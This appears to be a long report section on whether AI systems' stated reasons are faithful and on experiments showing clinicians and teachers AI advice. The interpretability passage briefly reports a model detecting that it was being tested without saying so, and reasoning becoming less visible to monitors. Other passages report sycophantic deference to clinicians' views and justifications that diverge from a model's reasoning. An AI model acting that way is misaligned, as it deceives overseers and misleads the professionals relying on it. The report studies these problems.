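There is less evidence on marking. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) studies software that rates teaching from lesson transcripts. It notes that nobody had systematically compared language models' rationales in education with methods such as SHAP for faithfulness. To do so, the researchers use each method to rank the transcript's sentences by importance, then remove the highest-ranked ones. If a ranking is faithful, removing those sentences should change the rating more than removing others.

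The word "faithful" can be confusing because it can mean that a grade follows the marking criteria or that the stated reasons match what produced the grade. *EDIT* (2026), which trains a language model to grade by a checklist, aims for faithfulness in the first sense. A grader might apply a marking scheme correctly and then write a comment about something else, or it might ignore the scheme and accurately describe what it did.

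A school could run a simple version of the planted-cue test by submitting 50 essays to the AI system twice, the second time with a note that the student usually gets top marks. If the marks rose by four points on average and no comment mentioned the note, the comments would be leaving out part of what determined the marks. They could still be plausible, and well grounded if every remark about the essays was accurate. The school should also submit some essays twice without the note to see how much the marks vary by chance.

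### When the cue comes from the doctor

In a clinic, the cue may be the doctor's own opinion. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested 21 versions of eight models, running every case 20 times. Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps on its own. It then saw the same case with a clinician's list and an instruction to do its own analysis.

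On average, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often when the clinician's list contained it and 5.4 points less often when the list left it out. The gain probably overstates how much the models' reasoning improved, because a model could get the right diagnosis just by copying it from the list. The losses varied widely. GPT-4o, an older model, lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing.

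The models repeated misleading next steps as well as bad diagnoses. Clinicians had rated some of these steps as potentially fatal, and GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of those in at least one run. Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11.1% at its most resistant setting.

A system that repeats a doctor's view can also produce a plausible rationale that accurately cites the patient's record. The doctor would then seem to have a second opinion when the system had mostly repeated hers. Suppose a doctor and a system each choose the right one of two diagnoses 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they agree, they are right about 94% of the time (0.64 ÷ 0.68). If the system instead repeats the doctor's view in half of the cases, they are right only about 86% of the time when they agree (0.72 ÷ 0.84). If it always repeats her view, its agreement gives her no further evidence that she is right.

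Arguing with the system doesn't reliably solve the problem. GPT-4o dropped its wrong diagnosis every time a clinician argued for the correct one, but it also dropped a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. With its reasoning mode on, GPT-5 changed its diagnosis much less often, abandoning correct diagnoses in only 6–7% of cases but accepting valid corrections in only 26–28%. So a doctor cannot tell from the system's agreement alone that she was right.

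Lopez and colleagues suggest asking more compliant models for a diagnosis before telling them one's own. When the clinician's message began by saying that she wasn't confident in her reasoning, three models largely recovered the accuracy they had lost to misleading lists, and still benefited from the good ones. The doctor considering treatment Y could easily do both. If she has typed that she favours X, she should give less weight to any agreement that follows.

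### Rationales built into the decision

Another approach is to design a system so that its stated reasons determine its output. In September, *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) introduced VERDICT, which does this for clinical trial matching (deciding which patients qualify for which trials).

A language model first translates the trial's requirements and the patient's record into logical conditions. It marks each condition as observed in the record, filled in by a stated policy, or unresolved. A separate program called a solver then works out whether the patient is eligible, which assumptions are behind the decision, and the smallest change that would reverse it. The language model then puts the result into ordinary sentences.

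Suppose a trial accepts only patients with stage IV cancer and adequate kidney function, and a patient has stage III cancer and no recent kidney test. VERDICT would classify her as ineligible because of the stage. It would also list adequate kidney function as an assumption and show that she would qualify if her cancer reached stage IV. Her doctor could check the stage in the record and order the missing test.

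In a blinded comparison, a clinician preferred VERDICT's rationale to that of ZSPM, which uses only a language model, in 13 of 16 cases, with three ties. Against LLMMatch, which also uses only a language model, the clinician preferred VERDICT's rationale in 11 cases and LLMMatch's in three, with two ties. The clinician rated VERDICT 5.00 out of 5 both for traceability to the patient's record and for showing what could be done next, compared with 4.25 and 3.12 for ZSPM.

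The samples were small, and the researchers deliberately included four cases in which only the rival system, ZSPM, had the right answer. The clinician never preferred ZSPM's rationale, even in those four cases. This may be reasonable, since a rationale that shows its assumptions is useful even when the decision is wrong. But it also means that a clinician's preference for a rationale is not good evidence that the decision is correct.

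A more direct test of faithfulness is to rewrite a rejected patient's record so that the stated reasons for rejection no longer apply. If those reasons determined the decision, the system should now accept the patient. The systems that relied on a language model alone accepted the patient in only 26.6% to 65.0% of cases. A clinician who audited a sample of the rewritten records judged about 80% of the changes valid. Even if every invalid change had left the decision the same, the best of these systems would have reversed only about 81% of the decisions it should have.

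VERDICT passes this test by design, but only for the facts as the language model has translated them. If the model mistranslates the record, the solver will apply valid logic to a false premise. VERDICT's answer differed from the official one in 59 of the 363 cases in one set. Ten of these differences came from translation errors and 31 from different ways of handling missing information. The patient records were synthetic, and real ones are usually longer and messier.

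In *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages*, Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea to genetics. Their software sorts genetic variants with an ordered list of rules. The first rule that fits a variant determines the outcome, so the software can report which rule selected or rejected it. Before anyone uses the rules, a program checks that each one relies on a permitted kind of evidence. It would block a rule that used a measurement of a whole gene as if it described a single variant. A school could use a similar check to keep postcodes out of its early-warning rules, though the check would not show whether the school's attendance threshold was sensible.

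Both designs suit decisions that follow from explicit rules, such as trial eligibility, some coverage decisions or whether a student has enough credits to graduate. They are harder to apply when choosing between treatments X and Y or judging an essay's argument, because much of the disagreement in those cases is about how much each consideration should count.

### Whether the reasons survive an objection

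Justificatory agency includes answering objections, so researchers have also tested how well models do this. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas, none of them specifically about medicine or teaching. They used another model to identify the type of argument in each answer and generate the standard critical questions for that type. For an argument from consequences, for instance, one such question is how likely those consequences are. They then used two models to evaluate the replies.

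The judges found a serious weakness in 18.2% of the defences, and two of the nine models produced about two-thirds of those weak defences. Most low scores came from hedging, and only 2.1% of the defences contradicted or abandoned the original argument. Whether hedging should count against a model is debatable. A doctor who learns that a kidney result is out of date should qualify her recommendation, and Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that concessions can be legitimate.

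They also compared the reasoning each model wrote before its answer with the justification it gave afterwards. Depending on the model, the two used different types of argument in about 20% to 42% of the dilemmas. Justifications appealed to consequences about twice as often as the earlier reasoning. Some of this difference may come from relying on a single model to label the arguments, and for two of the systems the reasoning compared was only the provider's summary. Still, the difference suggests that a polished justification can give the wrong impression of what a model weighed.

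A strong defence makes a justification more credible but is weak evidence that it is faithful, because a skilled advocate can defend a position reached on different grounds. Nobody in the exchange can be held to a concession, either. Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, questioned Claude Sonnet about a single short answer and found that it could discuss revising its view but did not clearly take responsibility for withdrawing a claim. If the doctor adopts the argument for Y, she is responsible for withdrawing it when it fails.

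### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to learn what a model is doing from its internal activity, which might eventually reveal reasons that never appear in the text. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully explaining how neural networks work, but now gives priority to safety research that could be useful immediately or within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

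Anthropic made this change partly because written reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI likewise found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Researchers running a planted-cue test on these models would therefore have less text to examine, and not finding a suspicious step in it would be weaker evidence that the model had not taken that step.

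One promising tool describes a model's internal activity in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one program to write the descriptions and another to reconstruct the activity from them, with greater reward for more accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had detected that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. Because training does not directly reward faithfulness, the descriptions also need independent checks. Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

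None of this research lets a doctor find out why a system ranked Y above X for her patient. It is mainly about detecting dangerous behaviour, and hospitals and schools generally cannot inspect the internal activity of the commercial models they use.

### Which property a professional needs

A plausible rationale does not by itself justify a decision. A patient needs reasons she can follow, but in these tests AI systems gave many convincing rationales for wrong answers.

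Any factual claim that the professional adopts must be grounded, but grounding is not enough. The rationale for Y could cite the kidney result and the guideline accurately and still leave out an allergy. The doctor has to judge whether anything important is missing.

The clinician can adopt sound reasons for Y as her own even if the system's rationale is not faithful, as those who consider faithfulness unnecessary maintain. But she needs a faithful rationale if she tells the patient that the system chose Y because of his kidneys, since that is a claim about the system. She also needs one if she uses the system's reasons to judge when its advice should change.

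The teacher more often needs the system's stated reasons to match what produced its output, because students use comments to work out what would raise their marks. An institution needs them to match when it investigates whether its software treats a group unfairly, since each decision may have a respectable justification.

Professionals can sometimes run a small test themselves. If the kidney result given as the reason for treatment Y is out of date, the doctor can enter the new one in a fresh session, without mentioning which drug she prefers. If the system now ranks X first, the kidney result probably mattered. If it still ranks Y first, the recommendation may depend on other factors, and she will have to find out whether any of them is a good reason for this patient.

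## Experiments that show clinicians and teachers an AI system's reasons

Most doctors will read an AI system's reasons and decide whether its advice seems right, and few will rerun a case to find out whether a stated reason affected the advice. Researchers have tested, mostly in medicine, whether reading the reasons helps people tell good advice from bad, and the results are mixed.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

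Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and one or two scans. They randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation (24 radiologists)
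- a differential diagnosis, which is a list of possible diagnoses, here the five most likely, each with a short justification (30 radiologists)
- a diagnosis with the step-by-step reasoning behind it (23 radiologists)

The radiologists typed in their own diagnoses, and the researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice.

| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
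|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| List of five | 65% for the first item, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 5.3 to 19.2 |

Only the step-by-step group did clearly better than the radiologists without AI. It also beat the single-diagnosis group by 7.2 points and the list group by 9.7. The amount of text does not explain the 9.7-point difference, because the lists were slightly longer than the step-by-step answers. When the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' experience and background, the advantage over no AI remained, but the advantages over the other two formats were no longer statistically significant.

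The step-by-step group also received more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right about 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 15 when it gave a single diagnosis and 13 for the first diagnosis on its list. One extra correct case in 20 can raise the accuracy of a radiologist who follows the advice by up to 5 percentage points, so it could account for much of the 7.2-point advantage.

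Spitzer and colleagues first adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, and radiologists still did better with the step-by-step format. They then looked only at cases in which the formats were either all right or all wrong. In these cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the single diagnosis and 77.6% without AI, and the step-by-step format had no significant advantage. These percentages are consistent with a comparison of only eight cases, and scores this high suggest that the advice was right in nearly all of them. The second check therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the reasoning helped radiologists catch mistakes.

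The researchers think it did, but their figures for adherence to GPT-4's diagnoses only partly support this. For the list, the figures measure adherence to the first item.

| GPT-4's output | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
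| Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists followed an AI system's wrong diagnoses much less often when it gave step-by-step reasoning than when it listed five possible diagnoses. But those who saw a single diagnosis with almost no reasoning resisted wrong advice just as well, so the step-by-step format may have avoided a problem that the list created. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and that doctors therefore stop considering diagnoses that are not on it. This cannot fully explain the errors, because in three of the seven cases in which the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second on the list.

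Radiologists' decisions depended much less on whether the explanation was correct than on whether the diagnosis was. When the explanation contained errors, radiologists in the step-by-step group followed correct diagnoses slightly more often. Those in the other two groups followed them 9 to 13 percentage points less often, so they did not ignore the explanation entirely. The researchers did not assign incorrect explanations at random, so the cases with bad explanations may have differed in other ways. A better test keeps the advice the same and adds errors only to the explanation, as *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did in ten cases.

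Radiologists accepted right diagnoses despite bad explanations, which may be a good sign, since a specialist can often recognize a disease from the scan. But accuracy alone does not show whether she can defend the diagnosis. Suppose GPT-4 correctly diagnoses a brain tumour but describes it as being on the wrong side. One radiologist confirms the tumour on the scan, while another trusts the text and repeats it when a surgeon asks what she saw. The experiment would count both as correct, though only the first has her own reason for the diagnosis.

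GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups, so no format achieved complementarity. The researchers used a version of GPT-4 from early 2024. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, which might make radiologists less alert to the remaining ones.

### Biased advice and heatmaps

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) deliberately made an AI system's advice worse and tested explanations of it. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked them to judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused it.

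Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which highlight the parts of the chest X-ray that influenced a prediction. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
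|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model did about 2.3 points less harm with the heatmaps, but that difference could easily be chance. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a modest benefit is still possible.

The heatmaps contained useful information. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, with heatmaps that highlighted low bone density. Low bone density is a sign of age, not pneumonia, so a clinician who understood the highlight had a good reason to reject the prediction. Jabbour told the university that clinicians need to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. An explanation can therefore be faithful and still not help the person reading it. A sentence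 such as "this model predicts pneumonia for almost everyone over 80" might have worked better than a heatmap.

Whether a hospital should use such a system depends on how often its predictions are biased. On these averages, the gains and losses would balance if the biased model made about a third of the predictions when heatmaps were shown (4.4 ÷ 13.5), or about a fifth when they were not (2.9 ÷ 14.2). The difference between these thresholds is as uncertain as the effect of the heatmaps, and few hospitals would know whether their own share of biased predictions was above or below either one.

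Heatmaps also added little in a study of 35 neurosurgeons described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*. The neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction, and to 88.5% when they saw a heatmap as well. The second increase was not statistically significant.

### Wrong suggestions and the reader's experience

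In *Automation Bias in Mammography* by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each one. Its suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which probably encouraged trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The radiologists gave the correct rating this often:

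| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists made fewer errors, but even the most experienced were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the radiologists did not also read the mammograms without AI, so the figures do not show how many mistakes the suggestions caused.

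*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, did include that comparison. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, with and without AI. When the software had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and only seven of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it.

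A system can also mislead by missing something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists' median sensitivity to cancer fell from 71% to 39% when the AI system wrongly gave no warning. The radiologists also looked at the cancers less. A better explanation may not help, because the system has highlighted nothing for the radiologist to question.

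### Wrong advice from language models

A language model can generate arguments for wrong answers, and training does not fully protect doctors against these arguments. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 2025 and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

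The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores on the three cases with errors by an average of about 28 points.

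*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a more recent trial, gave 72 physicians with AI training recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also received a warning, which showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light that the researchers derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher, but the trial does not show which part of the warning helped. A red light gives a doctor reason to check a recommendation, but she still has to find out what is wrong, and the other models may make the same mistake as ChatGPT.

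Researchers wrote the errors in both of these trials. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, instead studied mistakes that a system made on its own. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, software followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses with brief rationales. The physicians could submit up to three diagnoses, and at least one was correct in 74.6% of consultations with the software and 62.3% without it. The study's listed affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the software.

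When the software's main suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where the suggestion was visible. In the other consultations, the software ran in the background, and physicians made the same mistake 38.8% of the time without seeing the suggestion. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant.

The 38.8% matters for interpreting other experiments because some cases mislead people and software in the same way. A doctor who agrees with wrong advice may have reached the same conclusion alone. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI system's wrong interpretation. Some of those residents might have given the same answer unaided, as might some of the radiologists who followed GPT-4's wrong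 diagnoses.

### Why the medical results differ

These experiments differ in so many ways that their results do not directly contradict one another.

| Experiment | Participants and task | Poor advice | Reasons on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spitzer and colleagues | Radiologists, scans with short descriptions | Wrong in 4 to 7 of 20 cases, by GPT-4's own mistakes | Little or none, a list, or step-by-step reasoning |
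| Jabbour and colleagues | Hospital clinicians, causes of respiratory failure | 3 of 6 predictions from a biased model | None or a heatmap |
| Trial in Pakistan | AI-trained physicians, written cases | Planted errors in 3 of 6 cases | ChatGPT-4o's recommendations |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Family physicians, simulated consultations | The software's own mistakes | Brief rationales |

The clearest benefit came from written reasoning that specialists could compare with a scan. Heatmaps did not help a group of clinicians who mostly were not radiologists. Text may work better than pictures, or specialists may make better use of any explanation. In the dermatology experiments described earlier, laypeople deferred most when a language model explained the diagnosis. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to give specialists and generalists the same wrong advice, showing some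 people in each group a heatmap and others written reasons.

The share of wrong advice also affects what an experiment can show. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the advice was right. In such a study, an explanation that only makes people follow advice more often will appear to make them more accurate. If half of the recommendations are wrong, clinicians might become suspicious, or might be misled far more often than they would be at work.

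In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single or weakly designed studies and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. That is fair about the size of the harm, but the evidence for its direction is more consistent. Clinicians tended to do worse when the AI's advice was wrong, whether the advice was a rating, a prediction or a paragraph.

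Giving people the underlying evidence may be more useful than explaining the advice. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) asked 208 online workers to decide whether to rely on an AI system's verdicts about factual claims. The workers could open the two documents behind each verdict and rated these the most useful source of information, whether or not the verdict was right. They used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed weak. The workers were not professionals, but a doctor who has just read a clear paragraph about kidney function may likewise feel less need to open the laboratory report.

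### Teachers who correct a suggested mark

In education, the largest of these experiments gave teachers no reasons from the AI system. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others read that an algorithm had. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct. In one version four were correct, so the fair mark was 8, and in the other one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. The teachers then entered their own mark.

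When the suggested mark was 5 and the fair mark was 8, teachers' marks were off by about 1.4 points on average if the suggestion supposedly came from a colleague, and by about 1.6 points if it supposedly came from an algorithm. Both groups corrected only about half of the three-point error, although they could have found the fair mark by counting the correct answers. When the suggested mark was too generous, its supposed source made no significant difference.

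Goulas and colleagues report 22% more error under the AI label, based on a regression estimate of 0.30 points. The simple averages differ by only 0.20 points, or about 14%. Both differences are small compared with the error that both groups left uncorrected. Much of that error probably comes from anchoring, the pull of a number that people see before making their own estimate. The experiment cannot measure anchoring directly because no teacher marked the exercise without a suggestion. Some teachers may also have had good reasons for not giving every answer two points, but that would apply equally under both labels.

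The teachers rated the algorithm's ability and fairness lower than the colleague's, yet they were more willing to let its harsh mark stand. The researchers attributed over half of this effect to how teachers perceived the algorithm's ability and responsibility. But they measured these perceptions after the teachers had marked the exercise, so a teacher who had just kept a low mark might have rated the algorithm more highly to make sense of that decision.

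The same researchers have designed an experiment that adds reasons, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025). Teachers mark short pieces of work with no AI suggestion, with a suggested grade, or with the same grade plus some context from the marking scheme and a one-sentence rationale. Some of the suggested grades are wrong. The experiment should show whether the added material helps teachers reject wrong grades, but it can't separate the effect of the context from that of the rationale. The registry entry, last updated in October 2025, lists no results. Another registered experiment, *Teacher Biases and AI* (AEA RCT Registry), will test whether access to AI changes how much a student's name affects the mark.

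### Markers who can inspect each judgement

Reasons are easier to check when each one refers to a particular part of a student's work. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, tested software called FeedbackWriter in an introductory economics course, where 11 teaching assistants commented on essays by 354 students. For each marking criterion, the software highlighted the relevant sentences, assessed whether the student had met the criterion and drafted a comment. The assistants could move the highlight, reverse the assessment, and use, edit or ignore the comment. The comment box started empty, which the researchers hoped would discourage overreliance.

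The researchers assigned some assistants and their classes to use the AI suggestions for the first essay and the rest to use them for the second. Students whose assistants had the suggestions wrote revisions that were half a standard deviation better, roughly enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the 70th percentile. They did no better on a later test of the material. With only 11 assistants, differences between individual assistants could affect the result, though less than if each had used the suggestions for both essays or for neither.

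The assistants said that the suggestions were generally accurate and revealed errors they had overlooked, and that the software's mistakes were easy to detect and correct. That is plausible, because an assistant who sees that the software has highlighted the wrong sentence knows what to fix. But the trial did not include planted errors to test how many the assistants would catch.

If an assistant reverses a judgement, the software replaces its criticism with praise, or its praise with criticism. This calls for some caution, because the software gives her a fluent comment for either judgement, so the fluency cannot help her choose between them.

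The project also made the marking criteria more precise. In earlier interviews, one assistant thought "a thoughtful and well-reasoned solution" had to include a thorough explanation of why the solution would work, while another accepted a solution that the student had merely named. Instructors rewrote several criteria because the language model needed more detail. For example, they replaced "a thorough welfare analysis" with a requirement to explain why a policy caused a loss to society and to say that the loss was large. Assistants had the same detailed criteria with and without AI, so the trial did not measure the effect of the rewriting. The rewriting probably made marks easier to defend, because an assistant and a student can more easily agree on whether an essay mentions the size of a loss than on whether it is thorough.

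Software may agree less with human markers in other subjects. *When LLMs Help* (2026) found substantial disagreement between a language model and teaching assistants over how to grade mathematical proofs, although the assistants found its comments useful on work with major errors. The disagreement does not show who was right, but an assistant who adopted the model's grade would often have to defend a grade that her colleagues would not have given.

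An experiment can also be a poor test of people's judgment when the software is rarely wrong. In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, medical teachers classified exam questions by the kind of thinking they required. The teachers tended to follow the AI system's suggestions, and their accuracy rose. Since the system was right about 95% of the questions, following it was nearly always the best choice, and the result is little evidence of whether the teachers would have noticed its errors on the other 5%.

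None of these experiments used an early-warning flag. Researchers could test one by showing teachers the same student records with either the flag alone or the flag and the main factors behind it. They would need to include some students whom the system had wrongly flagged, such as one who had missed homework while in hospital.

### Measuring whether people can defend a decision

Most of these experiments measured accuracy, adherence or trust. A few also asked participants for reasons. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had changed a rating after seeing AI output. Their answers were split fairly evenly among having overlooked something the system pointed out, trusting the system more than their own first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When residents changed only their confidence,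 the main reason was trust in the system.

A resident who had overlooked a finding could defend the new rating by showing the finding to a colleague, but a resident who changed the rating only because they trusted the system would have to defend the system's track record.

In *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians*, experts reviewed five cases in which software had correctly classified a person as having Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment or neither. They rated their agreement with the prediction and with the software's reasons, and explained their ratings. They accepted both in 71% of responses and rejected the prediction, although it was right, in 15%. In the other 14% they accepted the prediction but thought the reasons were wrong, so they could not honestly have used those reasons to defend the diagnosis.

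Some trials of language models grade the reasoning that physicians write down. The Pakistani trial scored the evidence they gave for and against each diagnosis as well as the diagnosis itself. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that scored 50 physicians in a similar way. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that was not significant. According to Sánchez, the model alone scored 92%.

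These scores come closer to measuring justificatory agency, but they combine the evidence, the diagnosis and the proposed next steps, so a physician might lose marks for a wrong diagnosis or for a right one with poor support. She could also have copied her evidence from the model's answer without anyone challenging her on it. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that automation bias may decrease if people feel accountable for their decisions, but the mammography experiment did not test this.

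A direct test could take place after the decision, with the AI system's text off the screen. An examiner would raise one sound objection and one unsound one. For treatment Y, the examiner might correctly say that the kidney result is out of date, then falsely say that the guideline excludes patients over 60. The doctor should reconsider in response to the first objection and explain why the second is wrong. If she gives way to both or to neither, she has passed only half the test.

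## Experiments that require people to state their own reasons

Hospitals and schools can't assign an examiner to every doctor or teacher, but they could require people to write down why they accept or reject an AI system's advice. Researchers have begun to test whether this changes which advice people accept.

### Students who justified each choice

In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) ran an experiment in a data science course at a US university. Each student had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for a data analysis. GPT-4.1 then suggested eight improvements, four sound and four flawed by design. One flawed suggestion cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, another recommended an irrelevant data source, a third misinterpreted possible results, and the fourth put the hypothesis after a long stretch of background. Students saw an on-screen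 warning that AI content can include mistakes.

In the main comparison, 65 students simply accepted or rejected each suggestion, and 64 also had to write a brief justification for every choice.

| | Choice only | Choice and justification |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median time, students who did not accept all eight | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |

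The requirement lowered acceptance of all four flawed suggestions. Acceptance of sound suggestions rose slightly. The rise could easily be due to chance, but the students clearly did not become suspicious of every suggestion.

Having students decide on each suggestion separately made almost no difference, although Tao and colleagues had expected it to make them choose more carefully. In a third group, 62 students could accept all eight suggestions at once, and 32% did, compared with 31% of those who decided one by one.

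The experiment cannot show whether students benefited from stating a reason or just from spending longer on each choice. Being asked for a reason may also have made students suspect that some suggestions were bad, although suspicion alone would probably have made them reject more of the sound ones too. Researchers could test whether the extra time explains the benefit by asking another group to write something of the same length that involves no judgement, such as a summary of each suggestion.

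### What the students wrote

Many of the justifications were superficial. Vague endorsements such as "worth adding" were the most common reason, or among the most common, for accepting each flawed suggestion. Other students relied on a general rule, for example that extra evidence is always good, or repeated the AI system's claim that a change would improve the flow. Some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same comment, "Not really necessary".

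Students also made good decisions for poor reasons. Of those who rejected the suggestion with the invented theory, 24 wrote that the theory contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of these gave no other reason. Only 14 students mentioned a factual error. Some seemed to believe that a proposal should avoid counterarguments, so they might have rejected a genuine study on the same grounds. Their decisions count as correct in the experiment, but a lecturer could defeat their reason by asking why the proposal ignores contrary evidence.

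Even the poor written reasons were useful. A lecturer who reads that a student rejected a theory because it "goes against" her argument can correct the misconception, which a ticked box would not have revealed.

### From students to professionals

These results make it plausible that writing a short reason would help doctors and teachers reject bad advice, but the benefit could be very different from what it was for these students. A doctor knows much more about her subject than the students did, so she may find more errors once she stops to look. She may also find many of them without being asked for a reason, so asking would help less. But the mammography experiment showed that expertise doesn't remove the problem.

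Working conditions differ too. Half of the suggestions the students saw contained a planted flaw, whereas a doctor might see dozens of good recommendations before a bad one. The students justified eight choices in one sitting, while a doctor might have to justify that many every morning. But the activity was anonymous and ungraded, so the students had little reason to write carefully. A professional may take more care if colleagues will read her reasons.

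This would be fairly easy to test on teachers. Teaching assistants could mark essays with AI suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong, and half of the assistants could write a sentence explaining why they kept or changed each suggestion. Researchers would need to check the sentences as well as the marks.

### Committing to a judgement first

An older design asks for a judgement before the person has seen any advice:

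1. The doctor studies the case and records her diagnosis, ideally with her reasons.
2. The software shows its own diagnosis.
3. She keeps or revises hers, and the record retains both versions.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested a simple form of this with 199 online workers. The workers looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI system correctly identified that ingredient in 75% of cases. Some workers saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to either decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion. Buçinca and colleagues call these three designs cognitive forcing functions because they are meant to make people think before they accept advice.

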